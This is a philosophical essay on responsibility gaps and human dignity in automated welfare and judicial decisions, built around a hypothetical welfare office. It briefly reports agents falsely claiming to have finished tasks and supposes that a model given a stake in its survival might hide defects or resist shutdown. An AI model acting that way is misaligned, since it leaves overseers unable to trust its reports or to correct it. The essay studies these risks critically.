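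The head of the welfare office should have taken equivalent precautions. When selecting the model, he should have asked the supplier which past cases it was trained on and which kinds of claimant were rare among them, then had it tested on those claimants. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 monthly claims come from self-employed people and that half of the 200 mistakes concern them. The error rate is then 20 per cent for the self-employed and about one per cent for everybody else. A test on 200 files chosen at random would include about ten self-employed claimants. It would find about four mistakes, two of them in those claimants' files, and probably nobody would see a pattern. A test on 200 files from self-employed people would find about 40 mistakes.

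Supervision works the same way. If the officer reads 320 files a month at random, she finds only six or seven wrong decisions, but she would find about 64 if all 320 came from self-employed people. With a second officer, the office could read all 500 of their files. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term *span of control* from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, and argues that anyone who delegates to AI agents needs to know the equivalent number for a human overseer. A head who gives one officer 10,000 files has not tried to find out how many she can oversee.

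If the head skipped these simple precautions and they would have prevented the refusal, the claimant can fairly blame him, so there is no responsibility gap. But if he takes them all, and two officers correct every mistake about self-employed people, about 100 wrong decisions a month remain among the other 9,500 files, in no pattern that anybody can find. If the claimant's refusal is one of these, nobody was negligent, unless it was negligent to use the model at all.

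### Responsibility that comes with a role

Employers and parents are often responsible without having been careless. If a delivery driver scrapes a parked car, his firm has to pay for the damage even if it hired and trained him well. If a six-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, his mother apologises even if she was watching him carefully. Philosophers call responsibility for what somebody else did *vicarious* responsibility. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Goetze applies this idea to AI through "moral entanglement", roughly the idea that a person can be so closely bound up with something's conduct that she ought to answer for it.

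Role and tracing can make different people responsible. Suppose the head who bought the model retires in May, his successor starts in June, and the refusal goes out in July. By tracing, the retired head is responsible because he chose the model. The successor is responsible through his role. His only choice about the model was to leave it running, but he has the files and the power to put things right. The claimant will usually get more from the successor, from whom she can expect a correction, her arrears and an apology, but it would be odd to resent him for the refusal if he had only just arrived.

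The office also has no counterpart to the delivery firm's driver who could share the blame, so the case for holding it responsible must rest entirely on its role responsibility.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a related argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that what an AI "does" is often done by the AI and a team of humans together. The argument fits the welfare office fairly well, since the letter of refusal has the office's name on it. It also extends responsibility to the developers, who design and supervise the system. But if the whole team refused the claim, the claimant still does not know which member should answer her.

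### Accepting responsibility in advance

Perhaps someone could volunteer to be responsible for what military robots do. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a person of high military or political rank give a "blank check". Before any fighting starts, she accepts blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, even if only this agreement connects her with it. Anyone who refuses cannot have the post. Champagne and Tonkens compared this with medical consent, in which a patient takes on the risks of an operation, and with starting a job, which brings new duties.

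Kiener replies that to blame someone is to find a moral fault in her. Signing cannot make a faultless commander a fitting object of blame, just as nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring that she is one. If the commander is at fault, people can blame her whether or not she signed.

Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to the criminal law, which sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Kiener answers that such offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma and put the burden on whoever profits from the risk, none of which is true of a commander whose robots shoot people as they surrender. Her prior agreement does little to justify holding her responsible, because she cannot foresee what she is agreeing to. An army could make the arrangement fairer by letting her refuse responsibility in particular cases without losing her post, but she might then refuse and leave no one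 responsible.

Kiener keeps the idea of taking responsibility but changes what a person takes on. A person can make herself answerable to the people harmed, so that she owes them an explanation, and perhaps also an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener models this on the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. Someone who is promised a lift gains control over the promiser's obligation, because she can insist on the lift or release the promiser from it. Kiener argues that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, so that nobody treats the harm like property damage for an insurance company to process.

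Only someone involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way, since a stranger's declaration would be beside the point or even insulting. The declaration counts for more the closer the person was to the harm and the more important her contribution was. She can make it before or after the harm. An employer can make taking responsibility a condition of a job, because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than being open to punishment.

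The head of the office could undertake, when he is appointed, to answer for every decision the model makes. The claimant would then have a named person to write to and a right to a reply. The officer is closer to the refusal, but the head's contribution matters more. An office could abuse the procedure by making the officer sign the undertaking instead, and she would then owe explanations to 200 people a month for an arrangement she did not choose. Kiener admits that everyone might decline to sign the undertaking if it is optional, and that it can close a gap in answerability but not necessarily one in liability to blame or punishment.

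### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues give the fullest version of the view that responsibility does not require control of each decision, combining role, precaution and answerability. Their account is about AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without asking permission.

The main example is a secretary agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would use up the time she hoped to save, but checking only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. The agent might have a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on them. She would never have chosen this, and nobody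 could see it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues would have her do most of her overseeing before and after the agent acts, in a cycle:

1. She *specifies* an agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account where the rules run out, and when it must hand a matter back to her.
2. The agent *acts* within the agenda, and she steps in when it hands something back.
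3. She *inspects* what it did over many actions, looking for patterns she would not endorse and for commitments she forgot to write down.
4. She *revises* the agenda, and the cycle starts again.

The agenda does not have to be complete. Much of it comes from her role, since she had duties to her students and a duty of confidentiality before she wrote anything. She could leave most of this unsaid with a human secretary, because he would have learned it from training and from colleagues, and she could ask him whether he saw why it mattered. An agent has no such background, so she has to state it explicitly.

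This requires three things of the technology. She must be able to state the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, not only as a closed list of rules. A person must be able to read the records in the time available, which rules out a system that produces a million justifications. Her revisions must take effect reliably, and soon enough for the next inspection to test them.

#### Answerable without fault

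Baum and colleagues argue that going through this cycle conscientiously is how the researcher fulfils her duty to guard against the harms her agent might do. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the test is whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks warranted. It doesn't matter whether she foresaw or controlled that message.

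A person may do everything well and harm may happen anyway. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it, which they call *strict moral answerability*. In law, "strict" responsibility does not depend on fault. According to Kiener in *AI and Responsibility*, it is enough for this kind of answerability that a person caused or helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

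Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so this one owes the child's parents an answer. He may need to say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. But if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to do what a reason requires, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver can no longer protect the child, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Kiener claims only that the driver's being answerable best explains what we expect of him, and does not claim to have proved it.

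David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees about the driver. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has nothing to reconsider. He also holds that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver had none when the child ran out. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had an opportunity earlier, when he checked his brakes or chose his speed, because anyone who takes precautions against hitting people is already responding to the reasons against hitting them.

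This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that strict answerability keeps the control condition and applies it to precautions instead of outcomes. Someone who had no opportunity to take any precaution would not be answerable on this account either.

#### The welfare office

The account fits the welfare office only with some adjustment. The welfare model decides each file separately, so a person could in principle review every decision. More seriously, Baum and colleagues limit their analysis of responsibility to one person supervising one or more systems, and say it needs further work before it covers an institution. The analysis can therefore cover the head of the office as an individual, but not yet the office itself.

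Suppose the head writes an agenda under which the model must pass unusual claims to a caseworker, and he inspects the refusals every month. In the first month nobody has thought of the employer's letter, and the woman is refused. He spots the pattern at his inspection and adds self-employed claimants to those a caseworker must see. He still owes the woman an answer, even if he cannot reconstruct what the model did with her file. He might offer a *justification*, arguing that there was nothing wrong with the arrangement, or an *excuse*, admitting that the agenda should have covered her but arguing that he could not reasonably have known this. If he can do neither, she may go on to blame him.

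#### Illusion of control and moral luck

Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. The office could write an excellent agenda, hold a meeting about it every month and change nothing. They concede that their framework cannot prevent this, but argue that it makes such empty procedures easier to recognise. That helps only if someone outside the office can examine them. They accept that the people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge a system, and that others would have to provide these.

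Another objection concerns *moral luck*, the way a person's responsibility can depend on things outside her control. Two heads might write identical agendas and inspect with equal care, but only one might receive a claim that the agenda does not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that their account changes where luck enters without abolishing it. A head's responsibility no longer depends on whether the model happened to get a particular file right, but it still depends partly on whether the agenda happened to anticipate the files that came in. They regard some exposure to luck as part of having a role. This is easier to accept for answerability than for blame, because it is no great injustice to have to explain an accident that someone else was lucky enough to avoid.

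#### When not to deploy

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent until it can meet the three demands on the technology, rather than relax the demands. They think this applies now, because the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems fall short. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that catalogued eleven ways agents failed when researchers tried to provoke errors. For instance, some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

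This brings their position closer to the demand for retained control than it first appears. The researcher gives up control over each message, but she must keep control over whether to use the agent, on what terms, and how to change those terms. These requirements are nearly the same as the European Group's "whether, when and how", but they add a duty to inspect.

### Too many people to answer

Strict answerability applies to everyone who meets its condition, and with AI systems this may be many people. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software to speed up on clear roads, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault. Both are still fully answerable for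 it, although one may have a stronger obligation to reply than the other. Carol's involvement doesn't excuse Dan, because Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with a smaller slice for each person when more people are involved.

In the welfare office, the head, the officer, the supplier's engineers and whoever tested the model might all be answerable for one refusal. Kiener calls this an *abundance* of responsibility and admits that it creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical but singling out one person would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can avoid the dilemma by taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them to account. Kiener (2025) develops both ideas in a book. Baum and colleagues are less concerned, and regard the order in which people should answer as a tractable question of governance.

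Defenders of shared responsibility may be too relaxed about how it works in practice. If eight people owe a claimant an answer, each can plausibly refer her to another, and she may never get a reply. A named person who has agreed to answer first would probably help her more than eight who are all fully answerable in theory.

### Could the model be responsible?

The welfare model is not on that list, and most writers on the subject would leave it off. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) tentatively defended the contrary view by comparing AI systems with companies and other organised groups. People treat a company as an agent with its own goals and hold it responsible, although it has no body or feelings. The paper suggested that an AI system might also qualify as a responsible agent if it met certain conditions, such as being able to act on moral considerations. The welfare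 model clearly does not meet them.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign wherever doing so is useful, and sets aside the question of what a machine really is. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues think courts might one day do something similar to an AI agent that earns enough to cover its running costs and has outlived its owner.

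There are two good reasons not to do this with the welfare model. The first is that a ship is worth money and its owner may be impossible to find, whereas the model owns nothing and everyone knows who runs the office. The second is that it would make no difference to the model. DeBardeleben points out that a human operator knows she may lose her job for misconduct, but a model has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Engineers could try to give a model a stake in its own survival, but it might then hide its defects or resist being shut down. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also observes that an AI cannot currently be responsible in law because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

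### Is any blame missing?

Others share Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that there was never a gap to close. Tigard made the point in the title of a 2020 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Himmelreich (2019) disputed the premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argued that people can be responsible because they are in command. Königs (2022) asked defenders of the gap to say more clearly when it arises and why it is worrying. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that sceptics commonly think moral institutions are flexible enough to cope with new technology. However, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral problem has enough support to settle it.

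The best reply to the sceptics, and to Kiener, is that the original complaint was about blame, and they have supplied something else. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, observe that victims do not feel that justice has been served when nobody can properly be blamed or punished. An apology from a faultless official does not give them that feeling, so on this reading strict answerability leaves the gap open.

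Kiener responds that a responsibility gap exists only where someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap, because nobody needs to be. So anyone who claims there is a gap has to show that people still need blame once they have a fair practice of answering to each other. People can still blame someone whose answers show that he was at fault.

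This response is persuasive for single accidents, but it is harder to apply to an office that produces 100 undetectable mistakes a month and carries on. But the head controls the decision to carry on, and he knows roughly how much harm it will do. If he cannot justify that decision, he is at fault and there is somebody to blame. If he can justify it, for instance because caseworkers would make more mistakes, blaming him would be unfair, and it is hard to see why a claimant should be entitled to blame someone who acted rightly.

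The case for a gap is better when many people are slightly at fault. Suppose the engineers left one line out of the manual, the testers stopped a day early and the head skimmed their report. Each deserves a mild reproach, but together their lapses left a woman without income for months. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017) define responsibility gaps broadly enough to include this, since they count cases in which people are less accountable than seems fitting. Having many people at fault does not obviously help, because many mild reproaches do not add up to one serious one. But a large office of human caseworkers can go wrong in the same way, so this gap, if it is one, has more to do with organisations than with machines.

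## The case that dignity requires a human decision-maker

People who object to automated decisions on grounds of dignity can object even to correct ones, whereas questions about responsibility mostly arise when a decision goes wrong. Suppose a man applies to the welfare office in the same month as the woman, and the model correctly refuses him because his income is slightly above the limit. Some philosophers would say that the office may still have wronged him, because no human being considered his claim.

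Whether that is right depends partly on what dignity is. There are at least five influential accounts of what people owe each other because of it. Most of them address questions other than automated decisions, so their implications for the welfare office must be inferred.

### Five accounts of dignity

In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen quotes Kant's rule that people must treat humanity "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The rule allows people to use each other. A passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work does nothing wrong, provided she does not treat him as if he had no purposes of his own. A wrong refusal does not obviously break the rule, since the office does not use the claimant to achieve anything. But the office saves money by using the model, and claimants who are wrongly refused bear part of the cost.

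One common way to apply Kant's rule is to ask whether those people could in principle agree to the arrangement. A claimant could sensibly agree to a model that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do if the office explains its refusals and corrects errors quickly, but not to a model whose mistakes nobody looks for. If this is the right test, Kant's rule limits how the office may use a model but does not require a human to decide each claim.

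Ulgen makes a stronger claim, that dignity is the status of beings who can reason, judge and choose, and that respecting it means not letting technology diminish those capacities. One example is the algorithms that set students' grades when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them from sitting exams. Ulgen calls it immoral and reckless to reduce students to statistics without human judgement. However, these grades were also biased and unfair, so the example does not show whether accurate grades from an algorithm would have been an affront to dignity.

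The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity, the rank that a bishop or a duke had and a labourer did not. He argues that modern societies kept the idea of high rank and gave it to everyone. Jürgen Habermas described a similar change in *On the Concept of Human Dignity and the Realist Utopia* (2010). He held that "dignities" once belonged to particular offices and memberships, and that human dignity still depends on other people recognising a status, now that of a democratic citizen.

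Waldron sees this rank in legal procedure. A court may not deal with a person as a city council deals with an unsafe building, because she has her own view of how the law applies to her. The court must tell her the rule, listen to her evidence and arguments, and respond to them. The welfare office would likewise have to publish rules that a claimant can apply to herself, and give her a hearing if she disputes the result. A program can store her statement, but a hearing seems to need someone she might persuade. Waldron's account therefore supports having a human at the hearing, but gives less support to having one make the first decision, since offices staffed by people also decide most claims on paper.

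In a 1977 article, Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as a surgeon's skill. Recognition respect is giving due weight to someone's standing as a person when deciding how to treat her, whatever her merits. Darwall later explained this standing as an authority to make demands on other people. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) retell his example of a man standing on a woman's foot. She can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would then contain less pain, or hope that he likes her. He owes her compliance and usually an apology. Someone who thinks a demand is unjustified normally owes the person making it sincere reasons for refusing.

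A claim for a benefit is also a demand, since the claimant says she has a right to the money. So the office owes her either the money or sincere reasons for refusing it. It could perhaps give those reasons in an automatic letter, if the letter states the real grounds and someone in the office is prepared to defend them. But van der Rijt and colleagues argue that recognition has value only when it is genuine, and that insincere apologies are insulting because they merely placate or manage people. Dismissing a complaint as unworthy of a reply also denies the person's standing. On Darwall's account, then, a human has to answer the claimant at some stage, but whether a human has to decide her claim is open to dispute.

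The three philosophers focus mainly on chatbots. They argue that people offend against their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as an equal, because it cannot recognise them in return. Public authorities increasingly use chatbots on their help desks and make it hard to reach a person. The argument implies that pleading her case with a chatbot that said it was sorry would be worse for the woman's dignity than filling in a form, because she would not be tempted to treat a form as a person.

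Rainer Forst bases dignity on a right to justification. Nobody may subject a person to a rule or decision without reasons that she could not reasonably reject. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims an advantage he would deny to others, and general, so that they hold for everyone affected. The office cannot justify refusing the woman because she has no employer's letter, since the benefit rules do not require one. It must also justify using the model at all. If the model makes far more mistakes about self-employed people than about anyone else, the head should ask whether he would accept that risk for his own claim. Forst also thinks people are entitled to help make the rules that bind them. This all requires humans to justify the system to those it affects, but it does not obviously require them to decide each claim.

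Martha Nussbaum finds dignity in human need and vulnerability as well as in reason. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, summarises her view as holding that a life worthy of human dignity is one in which a person can cultivate central capabilities and so flourish. These capabilities include being healthy, planning one's own life, and living among others without humiliation. A claimant without income for months may lose several of them, so Nussbaum's account first requires that the money reach those who qualify. If the model makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, that counts in its favour. The process also matters, but mainly where it humiliates people or leaves them unable to run their own lives.

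| Account | What people owe each other | What the welfare office must provide | Must a human being decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Treatment as an end, never simply as a means | An arrangement that claimants could agree to | Not on the consent test; Ulgen would require human judgement |
| Waldron | The high legal rank that only nobles once had | Clear rules and a hearing | Probably at the hearing |
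| Darwall | Recognition respect | The benefit or sincere reasons, and a reply to complaints | Somebody must answer; whether somebody must decide is disputed |
| Forst | Reasons that nobody could reasonably reject | Real grounds for the refusal and for using the model | No |
| Nussbaum | The chance to develop central capabilities | Correct and prompt payment, without humiliation | No |

So a person can take dignity seriously and still let a machine make the first decision. The claim that dignity rules this out needs an additional premise about what it is to decide another person's case.

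### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka offers such a premise, starting from Darwall's recognition respect. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some roles give one person duties towards another in particular, as a doctor has duties to her patient and a judge to the defendant in his courtroom.
2. When a decision within such a relationship may change someone's life, recognition respect requires that a moral agent endorse it for that person, aware of what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
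3. An AI system cannot bear the moral weight of a decision.
4. Somebody who merely reports the system's output does not bear it either.
5. So a person whose case the system decides does not get the respect that others owe her, even if every human expert would have reached the same decision.

To support the third step, she argues that AI systems cannot take responsibility for a judgement because they lack self-consciousness, a human body and the shared vulnerability from which compassion grows. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. She adds that even if a machine could take that responsibility, people would still have to ask whether they should give it to something that does not share their obligations to one another. Her argument therefore does not depend entirely on the limits of present systems.

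People who build an automated system choose how it will treat borrowers or claimants in general, which weakens the possible reply that they are involved in every decision it makes. Susienka agrees that these are moral choices. A bank, for example, may design a credit model to keep out risky borrowers even though it will also turn away some safe ones. A welfare office could similarly set its model to avoid overpayments even though it will wrongly refuse more claims. Someone can make that choice without ever thinking about the particular woman whose claim the model will refuse.

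Susienka distinguishes the resulting "moral gap" from a responsibility gap. A moral gap exists when no particular person takes up her responsibility to another, whether or not there is an error to answer for. Susienka's demand is therefore harder to meet than Kiener's. If someone undertakes to answer for refusals, the woman gets an explanation afterwards, but Susienka thinks the woman was entitled to have somebody consider, before the office refused her, what the refusal would do to her life.

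It is hard to say exactly what the man with the slightly high income loses. If a caseworker had read his file and sent him a letter with the same wording, he could not have told the difference. This does not refute Susienka, because people can wrong someone without his noticing, for instance by mocking him in private. But private mockery expresses contempt, whereas an automatic refusal may involve no attitude toward him. A lack of attention is disrespectful only if somebody had a duty to pay attention. Nobody insults a stranger by failing to think about him, but a doctor insults a patient by deciding on her treatment without thinking about her. The argument therefore depends mostly on the duty in its second step.

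Susienka defends that duty partly by objecting to the use of statistics. She argues that a person deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report on people who share her postcode or whose parents behaved as hers did. She draws on JafariNaimi's criticism of the trolley problem, in which somebody can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a fat man into its path. The puzzle describes only his weight, and JafariNaimi suggests that people see how inhuman this is once they replace him with someone like their own teenage brother.

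The example shows how a description can leave out everything that makes someone a person. But Susienka goes too far when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who ignored survival rates would treat her patients badly. Relying on the missing employer's letter is wrong because it is irrelevant under the benefit rules, not because it is a statistical clue.

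### The wrong to the people who hand decisions over

Susienka thinks that outsourcing such decisions also degrades the people who do it. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that all adults need to take part in forming the values by which they live together. Democracy weakens when people feel their contribution makes no difference. She argues that if citizens get used to leaving serious decisions to machines, they will stop exercising the capacities a dignified life requires and may come to think they have nothing to contribute.

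Her best illustration comes from law. Following the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, she argues that anyone who says what the law requires must also decide whether to follow it. Some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, and juries have sometimes acquitted people against the letter of the law. Few caseworkers will go that far, but one who has to refuse a family because of a missing signature may conclude that the rule is bad and tell her superiors. When a model applies the same rule, nobody in the office has to feel the discomfort that might lead them to object.

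This loss would remain even if the model were always right. It might grow, because people would have less reason to keep practising their own judgement. Susienka thinks a single automated decision is already a problem, and that automating such decisions routinely would gradually change how people see themselves and one another.

It is less clear that the loss wrongs the decision-makers. The head of the welfare office chose the model and still has plenty of responsibility. The caseworkers lose the chance to exercise judgement, and they may not have had a say in the choice. If they voted to be rid of a miserable task, nobody else has wronged them, and Susienka would have to say that they failed in a duty to themselves. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition accept such duties, but many others think that people may give up a skill if they like. The argument is more persuasive about the public,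 which loses officials who notice when a rule hurts people.

Susienka doubts that having a person approve a machine's recommendation is enough, because people under pressure to conform will rarely override the system, and because each additional layer puts more distance between them and the people affected. By her standard, approval counts only if the person giving it makes the judgement their own, which an officer who spends 58 seconds on a file is unlikely to do.

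### Answerability, reciprocity and solidarity

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when people care how a decision is made as well as whether it is correct. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine produces it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would have been. Tasioulas suggests that the defendant loses reciprocity among fellow citizens, an ideal he regards as central to the rule of law.

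A decision on a benefit claim partly resembles each of these cases. Like the patient, the claimant mainly wants a correct answer. But she is also asking her fellow citizens for support from public funds, and a refusal is their official judgement that she has no right to it.

In an interview for *Community Perspective*, AI2050's series about researchers it funds, Tasioulas compared the case for human decision-makers to the case for trial by jury. People support juries because they value judgement by their peers, even if experts would reach better verdicts. He doubted that AI systems could adequately explain and justify their decisions or be answerable for them, and that those decisions could show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another.

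Ober and Tasioulas (2024) develop these ideas at more length in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. They begin with a serious case for AI judges. About 30 million legal cases are awaiting trial in India and 100 million in Brazil, and a right that no court has time to enforce is worth little. AI judges might be faster, cheaper and more consistent. Ober and Tasioulas question some of these benefits. For instance, when a judge must balance justice against mercy, there may be no single best sentence, so some variation between judges is harmless. But their main argument rests on three values that would matter even if AI judges made excellent decisions.

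One is *explainability*. A litigant wants the reasons that actually produced the decision, and those reasons should also justify it. Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, uses clues such as the names of the judge and the parties. It may correctly predict that someone will lose, but no court could cite those clues as its reasons for ruling against her. If the welfare model refused the man because of a feature that usually accompanies a high income, a letter citing his income would be true but would not explain the model's output.

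*Accountability* is another reason. Ober and Tasioulas accept that the people who deploy an AI judge are accountable for doing so, but they call this accountability "diffuse and distal", unlike that of a judge who has considered the particular case. The head of the office could explain to the woman why he bought the model, but not why he refused her claim, because he never considered it.

The remaining value is *solidarity*. A judge who shows mercy to someone with an abusive childhood may be thinking that she could have ended up in the dock herself if she had grown up the same way. A machine could impose an equally light sentence, but Ober and Tasioulas argue that the sentence would not mean the same thing, because the machine does not share the human condition. They think this holds even for a conscious machine capable of rational choice.

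Technical progress could allow machines to provide some of these values sooner than others. Engineers may build systems that give the real grounds for their outputs, and a machine with rational autonomy, if there ever is one, might be accountable. Solidarity would be the last value that machines could provide, but it matters least where the rules leave no room for mercy. If the law fixes the income limit, a sympathetic caseworker has to refuse the man too, although she might tell him about another benefit. Solidarity is a stronger reason for a human decision where officials have discretion, for example over emergency payments.

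#### A right with exceptions

Ober and Tasioulas propose a human right to a human decision, which would cover decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as eligibility for welfare benefits. For some of these decisions, the right would forbid the use of an AI system altogether. For the others, an AI system could decide, but the person affected could either opt out beforehand and have a human decide, or appeal to a human afterwards.

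If one claimant in ten opted out, the office would need 500 more hours a month for careful readings, or just over three full-time officers. If it offered only appeals and received 200 a month, the officer it already has could deal with them in 100 hours. But an appeal is harder on the claimant, who has to live without the money while she waits and has to know that something is wrong. The correctly refused man would have no reason to appeal, so no human would ever consider his case.

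In the interview, Tasioulas said he understood the right primarily as a right to have a human make the decision, not as a right of appeal. His proposal with Ober accepts an appeal as enough for some decisions. That makes the right easier to put into practice, but it fits less well with the reasons for having the right. If reciprocity and solidarity belong to the act of judging, an appeal provides them only to people who lose and then challenge the decision.

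Ober and Tasioulas admit that their case is not conclusive and does not settle which decisions the right covers. They would leave that question to democratic debate and expect different societies to answer it differently. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq found that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. Huq is a critic of the idea, although Susienka lists him among its supporters.

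### Judges who could stand in the dock

The thought that a judge might have been in the defendant's place has a larger role in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019). They expected the usual reason for keeping human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken as machines improve, so they looked for one that would last. They proposed that democratic equality requires *role-reversibility*. Anyone who makes decisions about others should be subject to the effects of such decisions herself, so that she and the people affected could in some meaningful sense change places.

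Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror may one day be a defendant herself, judged by twelve fellow citizens. A machine cannot go to prison, so it does not judge as one citizen among others. They conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

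A caseworker could lose her job and have to claim the benefit, so she meets the condition. But it is unclear how real the possibility has to be. A wealthy judge is unlikely ever to stand trial for shoplifting, and a man who rules on a claim for maternity pay will never make one. If reversal in theory is enough, the ideal may have little influence on how people judge, but if it has to be a realistic prospect, many human judges fail to meet the condition too.

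Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end is presumably to stop people from imposing burdens they would not accept themselves. A human judge needs this check because she has interests and may favour people like herself, whereas a model has no interests of its own to protect. The people who choose the model do have interests, but the office could make them subject to the model's decisions too, for example by having it decide any claim the head makes.

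This reply works well if role-reversibility matters as a safeguard against selfish or careless judgement, but less well if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, which is closer to what Tasioulas means by reciprocity. Both views are coherent, and people who disagree about them may differ only over how much it matters who judges them.

### Each case on its own merits

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*. This is the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them.

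The refusal of the woman's claim illustrates the point, because the model's output depended on how she compared with past claimants, not on whether she met the conditions.

But caseworkers generalise too. An experienced one has seen thousands of files and will have learned, rightly or wrongly, that certain kinds of claim are usually bad. The legislature also generalised when it set a single income limit for people with very different needs. A human being can notice that a generalisation does not fit the case in front of her, and look for information that the form did not ask for. That ability is valuable, but it only helps if she uses it, for example by phoning the claimant to ask about the letter.

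Individual justice also competes with consistency. Two caseworkers who judge each claim on its merits may decide differently for people in the same position, and whoever is refused can fairly complain. This is a good reason to treat parts of the benefit rules differently. Checking whether someone's income is above a fixed limit takes little judgment, so consistency should probably take priority there. The case for a human decision is much stronger when the rule requires "reasonable efforts to find work", because what is reasonable depends on the claimant's health, her children and the local bus service.

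### Cold officials, good design and distant roles

This argument may rest on too generous a view of human officials. They often decide by category, are short of time and do not think much about the people in the files. Some coldness is even desirable, since an official who responds warmly to claimants may favour the ones she likes. If a bored caseworker refuses the man after a glance at his payslip, he seems to receive no more respect than he would if the model refused him.

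Susienka can answer that a life-changing decision "ought not leave us cold". The bored caseworker fails in a duty, and the man can reproach her for it. A model has no such duty, so an office that uses one gives up the chance of doing better. This is a fair reply, but it makes the right a right to attention, and a human decision then protects dignity only when the decision-maker has time to attend to the case. With half an hour for each of the 10,000 claims, the office would need about 31 full-time officers. An office that cannot pay for them may meet the formal requirement with hurried staff and do no more for claimants' dignity than the model did.

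Fewer officers would be needed if the model could grant claims but left every refusal to a person. If 4,000 of the 10,000 claims look likely to fail, considering them carefully would take 2,000 hours, or between 12 and 13 full-time officers. This arrangement is easier to defend than having people decide everything, because few claimants would feel slighted by an automatic payment. Susienka's examples, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, are also decisions that go against the person.

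Some claimants might still prefer the model. Someone who has met with prejudice from officials all her life may feel that a machine treats her with more respect. Susienka would not stop people from having AI judges if they want them, and Ober and Tasioulas's opt-out leaves the choice with the person affected. These concessions are sensible, but they make it harder to claim that a machine's decision is always an affront. They fit better with the view that people have a right to choose who or what decides their case.

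Perhaps an office can also show respect through the design of its system. Designers who talked to self-employed claimants, tested the model on unusual files, wrote explanations that people can understand and made errors easy to correct may have thought harder about claimants than any busy caseworker. Universities mark exams anonymously for a similar reason, and most students take this as a sign of respect, although nobody "sees" them in Susienka's sense.

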